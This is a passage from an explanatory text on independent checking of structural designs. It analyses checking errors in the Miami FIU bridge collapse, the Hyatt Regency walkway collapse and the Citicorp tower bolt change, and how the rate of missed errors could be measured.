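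Competent engineers may get very different results on the same task. In a Swedish study by Fröderberg, their column loads differed by a factor of roughly three, far more than the 10 or 15 per cent that Firth expects between two sound analyses of a bridge.

Ordinary modelling choices can quickly add up to a large difference in the calculated load. Suppose the earlier six-metre floor beam, carrying 20 kilonewtons per metre, is joined by a second identical beam on the far side of one column. If the two beams are separate, each passes 60 kilonewtons to the shared column, which carries 120. If they are a single continuous beam over the column, the column carries 150 and the outer supports carry less. Either model can be reasonable, depending on the joint. Another engineer might also assume a heavier floor, or make a smaller reduction for the low chance that every storey is full at once. Three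 choices that each raise the load by 45 per cent would together roughly triple it, even if nobody made an arithmetic mistake.

If the designer calculates a force of 1,000 kilonewtons in a column and the checker calculates 1,500, one of them may have made an error, or both may have done reasonable work from different assumptions. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because it produces a number that neither model supports. The checker has to trace the difference to a particular assumption and find out whether that assumption is true of the building.

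A wide spread in results also makes errors harder to detect. Checkers who have learned that results often differ by 50 per cent will stop investigating differences of that size, and will then mistake a real error for a difference of judgement. On British highway bridges, the Approval in Principle reduces this problem. Both engineers work from the same agreed criteria, so any remaining difference between their results is more likely to be an error.

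The differences Fröderberg found would probably shrink as a real design developed, because an engineer who works out column loads for a study has no colleagues to consult and no drawings to finish. Still, the result suggests that competent engineers can reach different answers, and that when a checker's answer differs from the designer's, it is better to ask why than to assume the checker is right.

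### Why failures cannot give a success rate

Most evidence about errors in real structures comes from structures that failed. In 1976 Matousek and Schneider published a survey from ETH Zurich that is still a standard reference. A paper Matousek gave the following year describes the material as 800 construction failures. Love et al. (2011) cite the 1976 survey for the finding that gross errors can cause 80 to 90 per cent of failures in buildings, bridges and other civil engineering structures. Other surveys give different figures, partly because they classify causes differently. Stewart reports that human error accounts for up to 75 per cent of structural failures, and puts the share due to design errors at 10 to 60 per cent.

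Such surveys establish that gross errors are the main danger, and failure rates support this. Engineers can use the variation in loads and materials to calculate how often structures should fail, but Stewart notes that actual failure rates seem to be several orders of magnitude higher. Most of these calculations leave out human error, which is the most likely explanation for the gap. Some serious errors must therefore get past checking.

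But a survey of failures cannot show what share of dangerous errors checkers miss, because it leaves out the errors they caught. Suppose 1,000 designs in one country each contain a dangerous error, and checkers catch 90 per cent of them. In a second country, only 200 designs contain one, but checkers catch just half. Each country builds a hundred dangerous structures. If one in ten of these eventually collapses, each country will hold ten inquiries, and every inquiry will find that the check failed, although the first country's checkers are far better.

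West Gate nearly became one of those missing cases. If the independent checkers' final report had arrived in time and the client had stopped the work, there would have been no Royal Commission, and few people outside the project would have heard of the check.

Public registers of building disasters have the same limitation, since they leave out buildings that would have collapsed if nobody had corrected the drawings. Poland's building supervision office, for example, has kept a register since 1995 (Kobielak, Hutnik and Zamiar, 2015). Such a register is still useful for learning what kinds of error lead to collapse and whether disasters are becoming more common.

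Matousek and Schneider also estimated how many of the failures a further check would have prevented, but this estimate depends on hindsight. Investigators who know that a bracket failed can easily see that a checker who examined it would have noticed the error. Before the failure, a checker has hundreds of brackets to look at and no reason to single out that one. The estimate also concerns errors that had escaped every check actually made, which are likely to be harder to find than average. It may be a fair guide to whether an error was visible in the documents, but it is a poor guide to how many errors a real checker would find.

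### Records of errors caught in time

The missing information would have to come from the checkers. Germany, with its licensed checking engineers, looks like the best place to find it. For the government-funded project reported in *Forschungsprojekt Tragwerk-FMEA*, Dietz, Jahn and colleagues interviewed and surveyed checking engineers about errors common in practice. They used the answers to develop a method of preventing errors early, in which designers list how each part could go wrong and what the consequences would be. For this they only needed to know which errors are common, but calculating the efficiency of checking would also require knowing how many errors the checking engineers missed.

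Some people in the European debate argue that better qualifications and internal checks could replace independent checkers. In *Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017), a checking engineer tests this argument against cases from their own practice. Such cases can prove that serious errors sometimes survive a firm's internal procedures, but not how often, and people who check designs for a living are likely to remember the occasions when they were needed.

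British engineers can report errors and near misses in confidence to CROSS, a safety scheme that publishes the reports without identifying the people or projects. The near misses are valuable because they include errors caught before they did any harm, which rarely appear anywhere else. But reporting is voluntary. An engineer who finds a wrong load in a calculation will usually phone the designer and get it changed, and only the more alarming or embarrassing cases seem worth reporting. If the number of reports doubles in a year, errors may have become more common, or engineers may have become more willing to report them.

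A better measurement, which would work on ordinary projects without planted errors, is to have two checkers review the same design independently and list the errors they find. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first checker found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests an efficiency of 0.8. The second found 12 of the first's 20, which suggests 0.6. If the first checker's 20 errors are 80 per cent of the total, the design contained 25. The two lists together cover 23, so about two errors remain that neither checker found.

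Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. A client would need only one extra check on a sample of projects, and the results would give figures for real drawings and working engineers. However, like the formula for repeated checks, the method assumes that the checks are independent. If both checkers tend to find the easy errors, their lists will overlap heavily, the calculated efficiencies will be too high, and the estimate of what remains will be too low. The estimate would also leave out any error that neither checker could have recognised, because it would appear on neither list.

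## Why did the peer review of the Florida university bridge miss its fatal error?

The peer reviewer, an outside firm called Louis Berger, never checked the part of the bridge that failed. On 15 March 2018 the unfinished footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto the road below, killing a construction worker and five people in vehicles. Louis Berger had certified that it had reviewed the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. It had analysed the main members of the finished bridge, but not the connections between them or the unfinished span that stood over the road that day.

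The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, led the inquiry. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, and that inadequate peer review contributed.

### The joint that slid

The bridge was a truss, a frame of connected triangles. Most truss bridges are steel and have two frames, one along each side. This one was concrete and had a single row of sloping and upright members down the middle, joining the walking deck to a canopy. The NTSB could find no other bridge like it. With only one frame, the load had no other route to the ground if a connection failed.

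At the north end of the 53-metre main span, a diagonal called member 11 came down to the deck at about 32 degrees, next to an upright called member 12. The diagonal pushed on the deck like a ladder leaning at that angle. The downward part of the push pressed the joint together, but the outward part, towards the end of the bridge, was about 1.6 times as large, so the foot of the diagonal would slide unless something held it.

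The foot of member 11 met the deck at a cold joint, a seam left because the builders cast the members on top of the deck after it had hardened. Friction from the clamping force across the seam, along with the steel bars crossing it, had to resist sliding, which engineers call interface shear. FIGG calculated the joint's capacity as 0.9 times the sum of the clamping force and the strength of the bars. Beyond the joint, there was little except member 12 and the end of the deck to resist member 11's outward push. In the finished bridge, a pylon and a second span on that side would have taken much of that push, but nobody had built them yet.

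After the collapse, engineers at the Federal Highway Administration recalculated the joint for the NTSB. Their figures appear below beside FIGG's, rounded and converted to kilonewtons.

| Force at the joint (kilonewtons) | FIGG's design | Federal recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping force from the diagonal | 5,500 | 4,300 |
| Strength of the steel bars crossing the joint | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Capacity (0.9 × the sum of the two) | 6,100 | 5,000 |
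| Demand (outward sliding force) | 4,400 | 8,100 |
| Demand divided by capacity | 0.7 | 1.6 |

FIGG overestimated the joint's capacity by about 20 per cent because it applied a safety factor in the wrong direction. Designers normally multiply the weight of a bridge by 1.25 to be safe. But at this joint the weight also helps by pressing the surfaces together, and a cautious designer would reduce a helpful force in the calculation. FIGG increased it by 25 per cent and also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be on the bridge.

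FIGG made a larger error in the demand, underestimating the sliding force by nearly half. One of its four computer models of the bridge gave a better figure, about 8,900 kilonewtons, but FIGG designed the joint using two others, which gave less than half as much. The NTSB could not find out why. The trade magazine ENR quoted an NTSB investigator as saying it was "for reasons unexplained".

The figures in the NTSB's appendix also show an inconsistency in FIGG's calculation that the NTSB's findings do not mention. FIGG took the clamping force from the model with the large forces and the sliding force from a model with small ones. Both forces come from the same diagonal member, and at its angle the sliding force should be at least 1.6 times the clamping force, but FIGG's was smaller. An engineer who knew only the angle of the diagonal could have seen that something was wrong by comparing the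 two forces.

A recalculation would have exposed the error just as clearly. Four federal engineers each modelled the span in a different program, and their figures for the sliding force at this joint agreed to within about 2 per cent. FIGG's figure was 46 per cent too low, well outside the spread that Firth expects between sound analyses. Four of the truss's eleven connections had less capacity than the rules required, and FIGG's final calculations included no sliding check for three of the eleven.

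### FIGG's explanation

FIGG disputes that its design caused the collapse. It hired a forensic engineering firm, Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, which did its own analysis and physical tests. According to Construction Dive, FIGG said this work showed that the bridge collapsed because the contractor did not build the joint at member 11 to the state's standard specifications.

Those specifications require builders to roughen hardened concrete before casting more on top, because a rough surface grips better. The NTSB confirmed that nobody had deliberately roughened the surface at this joint. However, it concluded that even if the surface had been roughened to a depth of a quarter of an inch, the joint would have been too weak and could still have failed. Both capacities in the table use a friction value that applies only to a roughened surface, so the federal figure of 5,000 is already favorable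 to FIGG, and the demand still far exceeds it.

FIGG and the NTSB may be answering different questions. Design figures include safety margins, so a joint that fails the calculation may still stand. A rougher joint might have survived that afternoon without the design being adequate. FIGG's explanation also does little to excuse the review. FIGG's calculations assumed quarter-inch roughening at the joints between the truss and the deck, but its drawings called for it only at some other joints. Comparing the drawings with the calculations is a basic part of a check and would have revealed the missing note.

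The Miami Herald reported that engineers from three federal agencies all traced the bridge's structural distress mainly to FIGG's errors. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the NTSB relied on the Highway Administration's models. The third agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), ran its own structural analysis but also had access to the NTSB's draft material.

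### What Florida required and what it got

Florida put the bridge in its category 2, for complex or novel bridges. The closest British equivalent is category 3. The bridge qualified because it was post-tensioned concrete and used ideas and building methods with less than five years' history in the state. For such a bridge, an outside firm had to verify the design "using different programs and independent processes" from the designer's. This is stricter than the British rule, which lets both teams run the same program.

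| Florida's requirement | What happened |
|---|---|
| A firm with no other part in the project | Louis Berger had no other part, but the designer hired it |
| State approval for complex concrete bridges | The state had turned down the firm's application in 2013 |
| A different program from the designer's | Louis Berger used one |
| Independent confirmation of the design results | It analysed the members but not their connections |
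| A check of the bridge during construction | It analysed only the finished bridge |
| Comments and a letter from the reviewer with the 90% plans | The state agreed to accept the plans without them |
| A signed certificate with the final plans | Louis Berger signed one for each part of the bridge |

Louis Berger built its own model with a finite element program, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how each one pushes on its neighbours. The model gave the forces in the members, but a model like this does not on its own test a cold joint. An engineer has to split the force in the diagonal into its outward and downward parts and compare the result with what the joint can resist. This takes perhaps an hour for one joint, but far longer for every joint at every stage of construction.

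Leaving out the joints was a more serious omission than leaving out the construction stages. If Louis Berger had checked the joints, but only for the finished bridge, it might have accepted the one at member 11, reasoning that the pylon and second span would hold it in place. But the matching joint at the south end had no second span beyond it, and FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave a sliding force there of about 11,900 kilonewtons against a design capacity of 6,300. If Louis Berger's model gave a similar force, this check would have exposed the problem. A check of the construction stages that looked only at the members would probably have missed it.

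Florida's manual did not specifically require a reviewer to check every connection, and the NTSB thought that such a rule might have prevented the collapse. Even without the rule, a reviewer who has to confirm the design results of a truss can hardly leave out the connections between its members. The summary of the NTSB's report states that no specific guideline required reviewers to examine construction stages, but its analysis states that the design codes in Louis Berger's scope of work did. The analysis seems right. OSHA's *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (Ayub, 2019) also treated the omission as a violation of the state's requirements.

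### How a full review became a partial one

In September 2015, FIGG and the contractor, MCM, submitted a proposal in which a different FIGG office would review the design. State officials told FIGG at a meeting on 30 June 2016 that this was not acceptable. By then FIGG had agreed on a contract with MCM that included no money for an outside reviewer.

FIGG received three bids for the review. Louis Berger asked for $110,000 and ten weeks, including an analysis of the connections. The other two firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger wrote to FIGG that its quote was for a very thorough review with independent models, warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, and asked for a chance to revise its offer. The next day FIGG confirmed by email a fee of $61,000 for the original scope of work. Louis Berger agreed and cut the time to seven weeks to suit FIGG's schedule.

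The contract still required a full review under the state's manual. After the collapse, Louis Berger's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections at the beginning, but that the budget and time for it "was not agreed upon with the designer". He also said that analysing the construction stages was outside the firm's scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope. Louis Berger had agreed to do the whole review for 55 per cent of its first price, and it then did roughly what it thought the lower price would cover.

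Firth estimated that a full independent check would cost under half a per cent of the construction cost. The $61,000 fee for the Miami project was just over half a per cent of the main federal grant of $11.4 million, which also paid for street works. By this measure the fee was not absurdly low, at least for an ordinary bridge. But Louis Berger had priced this job, with its unusual joints and several stages of construction, at nearly twice as much. A firm that can't do the work for the price on offer can refuse the job or get the client to agree in writing to a smaller scope. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the firm's explanation "disingenuous and unconscionable".

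Money probably limited the review more than time did. Under the seven-week schedule, the review of the superstructure, the part of the bridge above its supports, was due on 5 October 2016. Louis Berger did not certify the superstructure until 10 February 2017, four months later. The design may have run late too, but there was apparently time to look at the joints. A reviewer on a fixed fee has little reason to spend spare weeks on extra analysis.

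The arrangement gave nobody much reason to want a thorough check. FIGG chose the reviewer, negotiated the price and set the schedule. It needed a signed certificate to get its plans accepted, and one from a cheap review was as acceptable as one from an expensive review. Unless FIGG doubted its own design, which it evidently did not, extra analysis could only bring it delay and awkward questions. Louis Berger was competing with a firm that had offered to do the job for $63,000. MCM did not agree to pay for the review until four days before the last certificate.

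Lack of competence probably mattered less. Florida required firms reviewing complex concrete bridges to have at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience of designing such bridges. When Louis Berger's predecessor applied for approval in 2013, the state found that its engineers did not have enough experience. But by his own account, the engineer who did the review knew that the connections needed checking and had proposed to do it. More experienced engineers might have insisted on the analysis, or spotted the mismatch between the clamping and sliding forces at a glance, though they would have faced the same fee.

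### What the certificate hid

Between September 2016 and February 2017, Louis Berger sent the university signed and sealed certificates for the foundations, the supporting structure and the superstructure. The firm's engineer certified in them that an independent review had verified the plans and that the plans complied with the contract's requirements. The firm signed the first on 13 September, three days before the date of its own contract.

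An incomplete check is often better than none if everyone knows what it leaves out. Louis Berger could have stated in its letter, at no extra cost, that it had analysed only the members of the finished bridge. Any engineer who read that would have asked about the joints, and the state would then have had to decide whether to accept the gap or make someone fill it. Because the certificates concealed the gap, people who relied on them were probably worse off than they would have been with no review, when they would at least have known that nobody had checked.

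The state's website wrongly listed Louis Berger as approved for complex concrete bridges because of an error in transferring paper records. In July 2016 Louis Berger cited the website when it told FIGG that it was approved, although the state had told Louis Berger otherwise in a 2013 letter. FIGG could have asked to see a letter of approval, and the state could have checked its own files when the certificates arrived, but neither did. State officials later said that the website was only informational and that the companies involved were responsible for checking a firm's qualifications.

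Officials also gave up a chance to see what the reviewer was checking while the review was in progress. The reviewer should have submitted a list of all its comments and the designer's replies with the 90 per cent plans, but in August 2016 the state agreed to accept the superstructure plans without one. It later argued that the final certificate had served the same purpose because the final review included the earlier work. But the certificate gave only a general assurance, while someone reading the list might have noticed that it contained nothing about the connections. In November 2017, four months before the collapse, the state asked for the review documents as part of a quality check. FIGG sent them the same day, and the state acknowledged receiving them.

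The state's own engineers also did what the state called a high-level review of the plans, without doing calculations or reading FIGG's. At the June 2016 meeting, they told FIGG to pay particular attention to interface shear at the joints through all the stages of tensioning. Interface shear was the mechanism that brought the bridge down 21 months later. FIGG replied that it had discussed the matter and that the final design would verify the stresses. The state had marked its written comments as for information only, with no response required, and nobody followed them up with a calculation. The NTSB's account does not mention anyone passing the warning to Louis Berger, whose job was to do such calculations.

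In their overview check, the state's reviewers identified the right danger but could not tell whether the design was safe against it. The state relied on the peer review for the calculations, and the peer review did not produce them. By the NTSB's count, 37 people commented on the plans through the state's online system, but none of them recalculated the joint.

### The cracks and the last repair

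The builders saw warning signs almost three weeks before the bridge collapsed. The contractor had cast the main span beside the road, and on 24 February 2018 workers removed the temporary supports, leaving the span to carry its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found a break at the foot of member 11. On 10 March a crew moved the span, which weighed about 860 tonnes, onto its piers. Workers then loosened two steel rods inside member 11 that were needed only for the move, and the cracks grew much worse. Some were more than 40 times as wide as engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete.

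MCM sent FIGG photographs on 12 March and described some of the cracks as large and of concern. FIGG replied twice the next day that the cracks were not a safety issue. Because the cracks had been smaller before the crew loosened the rods, it recommended tightening them again. On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's engineer of record inspected the cracks and met the university, the contractor, the state and the university's inspectors. According to Ayub, the engineer acknowledged that his calculations could not reproduce the cracks and that he did not know their cause, but said more than once that they were not a safety concern. The inspectors told him that the cracks were getting longer every day.

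The inspectors said they also asked for a peer review of the repairs before anyone carried them out. A crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. The crew had just finished when the joint burst at about 1.46 that afternoon. Six lanes of the road below were still open to traffic.

FIGG's engineer of record later told investigators that the tightening had not needed a review because it only returned the bridge to a "pre-existing condition". The NTSB disagreed and held that it was a change to the design, which required an independent review and an engineer's seal. Tightening the rod could not restore the bridge's earlier condition, because the span now rested on different supports from those in the casting yard, the cracks in the concrete were far larger, and the upper part of the joint had already moved north.

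The geometry of the joint should also have made FIGG hesitate. Each extra 100 kilonewtons of tension in a rod along member 11 pushed the joint outward by about 85 kilonewtons and clamped it by only about 53. Even with the friction the design assumed, tightening pushed the joint apart more than it held it together. FIGG had some evidence for tightening, since the cracks had grown when the crew slackened the rods. But when observation and calculation conflict and the designer can't explain the damage, it is worth waiting for a second engineer's opinion. A reviewer could have raised this objection within an hour, and propping the span and closing the road would have protected people in the meantime.

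The other parties deferred to FIGG. Ayub criticised the contractor and the inspectors for failing to use their own judgement, and Landsberg thought every organisation had reasoned that the bridge must be safe if the engineer of record was satisfied. They may also have been reassured because they believed another firm had already checked the whole design.

### What Florida changed

The NTSB recommended that Florida require peer reviewers to check the force calculations for all connections on every category 2 bridge. It also recommended that reviewers produce the state's letter of approval before signing a certificate, and that FIGG obtain this letter before hiring a reviewer. It wanted state staff to monitor and inspect any uncommon bridge design that a local body, such as the university, builds with federal money. The agreements for these federally funded local projects should also require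 those in charge to close the bridge and the road beneath it, and prop up the whole span, as soon as structural cracks appear, the NTSB recommended.

Florida had already acted on part of the problem when the NTSB adopted its report in October 2019. A law signed that July requires the state's transport department to check whether the plans for any project on, over or under a state road meet its design standards, whoever pays for the project. The department was also drafting rules that would let it reject designs by local bodies and put qualified structural engineers in charge of monitoring cracks.

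The law would probably not have saved this bridge, because the state had reviewed its plans several times without checking the calculations. A requirement to check every connection would have had a much better chance, since it would have made the missing analysis hard to overlook and even harder to drop in negotiations. But that requirement is closely tailored to this accident, and the next novel bridge may be weakest somewhere other than a connection. None of the NTSB's recommendations changed who hires the reviewer or how the fee is set. A designer in Florida could still choose the reviewer, negotiate the price down and receive the same certificate, none of which FIGG could have done under the traditional German arrangement.

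## What happens when a design is changed after it has been checked?

When a design is changed after it has been checked, the check no longer covers whatever the change affects, although the stamps and certificates stay on the drawings. In Miami, FIGG treated the last tightening of the rods as a return to an earlier condition that needed no review. The best-known case began in early 1979 at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways were to hang from the roof, one above the other. At each hanging point, a steel fabricator replaced one long rod with two shorter ones to make assembly easier. The change doubled the load on the connections that gave way in July 1981, when the walkways fell and killed 114 people.

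### From the designer's drawings to the workshop

The designer's drawings show the main members of a steel structure, their sizes and how they fit together. They seldom give the length of every piece or the position of every hole, so the fabricator, the firm that cuts and welds the steel, redraws each part in enough detail for its workshop. Preparing these shop drawings can involve design work. *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016) reports that structural engineers in Kansas City customarily left the design of most ordinary steel connections to the fabricator.

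The fabricator then sends the shop drawings out for review. At the Hyatt, the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped them. The specifications allowed no work to start until the structural engineer had approved them, according to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*. Once the shop drawings are approved, the workshop works from them and has little reason to look at the designer's originals.

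Each reviewer's stamp tends to cover less than the next person assumes. A contractor mainly checks that the parts will fit the building and the other trades' work. Under standard American contracts, an architect's review does not approve safety precautions or construction methods, according to IRMI's *Design Professional Review of Submittals under the AIA Documents*. The structural engineer's stamp normally means that the fabricator has understood the design, and Bernhardt warns against relying on this review to find the designer's own errors. But a fabricator who gets a stamped drawing back may well conclude that the engineer has checked the strength of everything on it. All three reviewers can therefore stamp a connection without anyone calculating how much load it can carry.

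The city had approved the design too. The surviving notes from its review of the walkways are about fire, and they led to an agreement to box in the steel with gypsum board. The board made up about 13 per cent of a typical span's weight, according to *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) by the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. The Bureau never obtained the structural calculations, so it is unclear whether they included this weight.

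### One rod or two

Three walkways crossed the hotel's atrium, which was about 15 metres high. The fourth-floor walkway ran directly above the second-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Each walkway rested on three steel crossbeams with a hanger rod near each end, so it had six connections between beam and rod. The fabricator made each crossbeam by welding two C-shaped lengths of steel into a hollow box. The rod passed through holes in the box, and the beam rested on a nut and washer underneath.

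In the designer's drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. If *P* is the load that one walkway puts on one connection, the rod's tension was *P* below the fourth floor, where it carried only the second-floor walkway, and 2*P* above the fourth floor, where it carried both. The nut under the fourth-floor beam carried the difference, *P*, which was the load of the fourth-floor walkway. The second-floor walkway's load went up the rod without entering the fourth-floor beam.

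In the version the fabricator built, the upper rod stopped at a nut under the fourth-floor beam. A second rod hung from a nut on top of the same beam, 102 millimetres further in, and ran down to the second floor. The second rod pulled the fourth-floor beam down with a force of *P*, and the fourth-floor walkway added another *P*. Only the nut on the upper rod held up that end of the beam, so it had to push upwards with a force of 2*P*.

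When two people hang from the same rope, each needs a grip strong enough for their own weight. If the lower person lets go of the rope and holds the other's legs instead, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's grip must now support both of them.

The pull on the roof and the forces in the rods were the same in both versions, with the rods carrying 2*P* above the fourth floor and *P* below it. An engineer who checked the rods and the roof but not the beams would have found that the change made no difference. The change also had an obvious practical benefit, because the fabricator no longer had to cut a screw thread along a great length of a single rod to get a nut up to the fourth-floor beam.

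### What the tests found

On the evening of 17 July 1981, between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the atrium for a dance. At about 7.05 both walkways fell on to the crowd. A connection at the middle crossbeam of the fourth-floor walkway probably failed first. The nut pulled up through the bottom of the box beam, and the neighbouring connections could not take the extra load. The National Bureau of Standards counted 113 dead, and later accounts give 114.

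The Bureau weighed the wreckage, tested copies of the connection, and estimated from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people had been on the two walkways. It also ruled out dancing as a significant cause. Its main figures appear below, converted to kilonewtons. The code did not state an ultimate capacity directly, so the Bureau multiplied the design load by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that could apply.

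| Force at one connection (kilonewtons) | One continuous rod, as drawn | Two offset rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load at the fourth floor | 90 | 181 |
| Ultimate capacity expected under the code | 151 | 302 |
| Average capacity estimated from tests | 91 | 83 |
| Capacity as a share of that expected | 60% | 27% |
| Greatest load on any connection that evening | 51 | 95 |

The original connection was therefore already well below the code requirement. It could only just carry its full design load. The two-rod version could barely carry the walkways themselves, and they had stood for a year with almost no reserve. At the most heavily loaded connection, the structure's own weight accounted for 84 of the 95 kilonewtons and people for only 11.

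*Hyatt‐Regency Walkway Collapse* reported in 1983 that other engineers had tested simple replicas and that their results generally agreed with the Bureau's. The paper also examined ways to strengthen the connection, including a heavy washer plate to spread the load and a plate across the end of the beam.

From the table, both errors appear to have been necessary for the collapse that evening. With the original rods, the weak connection would have had a capacity of 91 against a load of 51, and the National Bureau of Standards agreed that it would have held. If the designer had provided the capacity of 151 that the code required for the original rods, the changed version would probably have held too, since the load after the change was 95. The tests found the two-rod version slightly weaker than the single-rod one, but the difference was smaller than the margin between 151 and 95.

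The third-floor walkway supports this reading. It had the same kind of connection but kept its single rods, and it stayed up. It was still unsafe: it was wider than the others and had only 53 per cent of the expected capacity. By the Bureau's figures, a crowd as heavy as the code required designers to assume would have overloaded its connections. If the fabricator had never changed the rods, a walkway might still have collapsed later, or they might all have stood for decades because no crowd was ever heavy enough.

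The Hyatt design was therefore already unsound before it was changed. Nobody appears to have calculated the strength of the original connection, and the change doubled the load on it. A proper check of either version would have found that the connection was too weak.

### How the connection got through

Jack Gillum was the engineer of record at the structural engineering firm, later renamed G.C.E. International, and Daniel Duncan ran the project day to day. The first project engineer and the senior designer had left early on. Construction often ran ahead of the completed design because the owner wanted the hotel quickly.

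Duncan and the fabricator, Havens Steel, each thought the other had done the calculation for the connections between the crossbeams and the rods. Duncan later testified that he had intended Havens to design them. But according to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), the drawings showed a connection and gave no loads for it, so Havens took it to be an engineer's finished design. Havens then became too busy to complete the shop drawings and passed them to an outside detailer, a specialist in drawing steel parts. The detailer also assumed that somebody had designed the connection, because it was already on the drawing and no note asked for a design check.

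The custom of leaving connections to the fabricator made this misunderstanding more likely, and it did not suit this connection. The custom works for standard joints, which a fabricator can design from familiar rules. At the Hyatt, the nut pressed on the edges of two thin pieces of steel where they met at a weld, an arrangement the ordinary rules did not cover. Bernhardt concludes that the connection was not a typical detail that a fabricator could design.

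Accounts conflict on how the engineers came to accept the second rod. Havens testified that it telephoned G.C.E. for approval. G.C.E. denied receiving the call at the disciplinary hearing, according to Texas A&M University. In 2007, Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), set out Gillum's side of the case. He said the structural engineer approved the change verbally on the understanding that a written request would follow, but Havens never sent one. Bernhardt's account, which draws on a chronology by the engineer Gregory Luth, also describes a conditional approval.

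Whether the call happened matters for judging who was honest, but less for understanding how the connection was approved. If it happened, an engineer accepted the change without calculating its effect. Otherwise, G.C.E. first accepted the change by stamping the drawing. Either way, the drawing showed the second rod.

G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979, with a request for quick approval, and returned them ten days later with Gillum's review stamp. A technician had checked sizes and materials, and Duncan had looked at portions of the set. The firm's policy called for a detailed check of special connections like this one, but nobody did one.

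The technician did ask about the strength of the steel in the hanger rods, and Duncan replied from memory without checking. The rods were also too weak, although they did not cause the collapse. In the steel used, each could safely carry about 93 kilonewtons, but the code required 181 in the upper length. Even the stronger steel that the designers had intended would have allowed only 155. Anyone who calculated the force in the upper rod to answer the technician would have found the 181 kilonewtons, and might well have asked how the beam would transfer that force to the rod.

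Another opportunity came in October 1979, when more than 250 square metres of the atrium roof fell during construction. Gillum's firm promised to check all the steel connections in the structure, not only those in the roof. Someone asked about the rod steel again, but nobody followed it up. The owner hired another engineering firm, but only to find out why the roof had failed. The architect's log for 30 October records a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium connections. The National Bureau of Standards quotes the entry but doesn't say what the comment was, so it may have had nothing to do with the rods. G.C.E. later assured the owner and the architect that the whole atrium was safe.

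The owner had a part in this too. G.C.E. said it had asked the owner three times to pay for a representative on site, and that the owner had declined because of the cost. A site engineer might have noticed the second rod, but their main task is to compare the structure with the approved drawings, and the walkways matched the approved shop drawings.

### Who was responsible

Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Gillum, Duncan and the firm in 1984. After a long hearing, a state commission issued 442 pages of findings, ruled that all three had been grossly negligent and revoked their licences. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in 1988.

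The court found that Duncan had approved the change, recommended it to the architect and approved the shop drawings without confirming that the connection was sound. Rechtien reports that Duncan later admitted he had not done the work needed to confirm this. Gillum argued that custom allowed engineers to rely on the fabricator to design the connections. The court replied that Missouri's statute overrode the custom, and that Gillum, by sealing the plans without qualification, had become responsible for the whole engineering project and its documents, including the connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not".

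ASCE was more lenient. Its conduct committee recommended expelling Gillum, but its board found him only vicariously responsible, meaning responsible for other people's work, and suspended him for three years. A grand jury found no evidence that the design professionals had acted illegally.

The court's rule prevents a designer and a fabricator from each blaming the other. But by Gillum's account he supervised about ten engineers, each running six or seven projects, and nobody can personally check the connections on 60 or 70 projects. Making one person answerable therefore prevents collapses only if that person assigns the checking to someone else and makes sure it is done. G.C.E. had a suitable written rule, and the court treated the firm's failure to follow it as proof of negligence.

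### Bolts in place of welds

The Citicorp tower in New York, which opened in 1977, also had a late change to its connections. The 59-storey building stands on a central core and four columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Diagonal steel braces carry much of its weight and the force of the wind to those columns. The design called for full-strength welds where lengths of brace met, but the steel contractor proposed bolts, which were cheaper and quicker, and the designer's office agreed.

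A full-strength weld is about as strong as the steel it joins, so the exact force in the joint hardly matters as long as the brace is strong enough. A bolted joint is only as strong as its bolts, so engineers must calculate the force correctly to know how many bolts to use. The office sized the bolts for wind blowing squarely against one face of the tower and did not consider quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two faces at once.

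In 1978, a student's question led William LeMessurier, the tower's structural engineer, to re-examine it. He calculated that quartering winds, which blow towards a building's corner, would raise the wind force in some braces by 40 per cent and the pull on their bolts by 160 per cent. The pull on the bolts rises more because the building's weight compresses the braces, so the bolts resist only the pull that exceeds this compression. Suppose wind on one face pulls with a force of 100 and the weight pushes back with 75, leaving the bolts to resist 25. If the wind's pull rises to 140, the bolts must resist 65, an increase of 160 per cent.

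LeMessurier estimated that a storm expected about once in sixteen years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that reduced its sway. Over the following months, welders worked at night to attach steel plates over about 200 joints. The public did not learn the full story until 1995.

The danger may have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. In 2019, engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, reassessed the tower with modern methods, concluded that quartering winds were not the threat he had believed, and suggested re-examining whether the repairs had been necessary. The subtraction in the bolt calculation helps explain how the conclusion could change so much. In the example above, if quartering winds raised the wind's pull by 10 per cent instead of 40, the force on the bolts would rise by 40 per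 cent instead of 160.

The NIST result makes Citicorp a much weaker example of a near-disaster, but approving the bolts was still careless. In 1977 the office did not know whether the bolted joints were safe in a quartering wind, because it had not calculated the forces. That omission mattered less while the joints were welded, but the change to bolts required a more careful analysis than the office had done.

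### How much to check again

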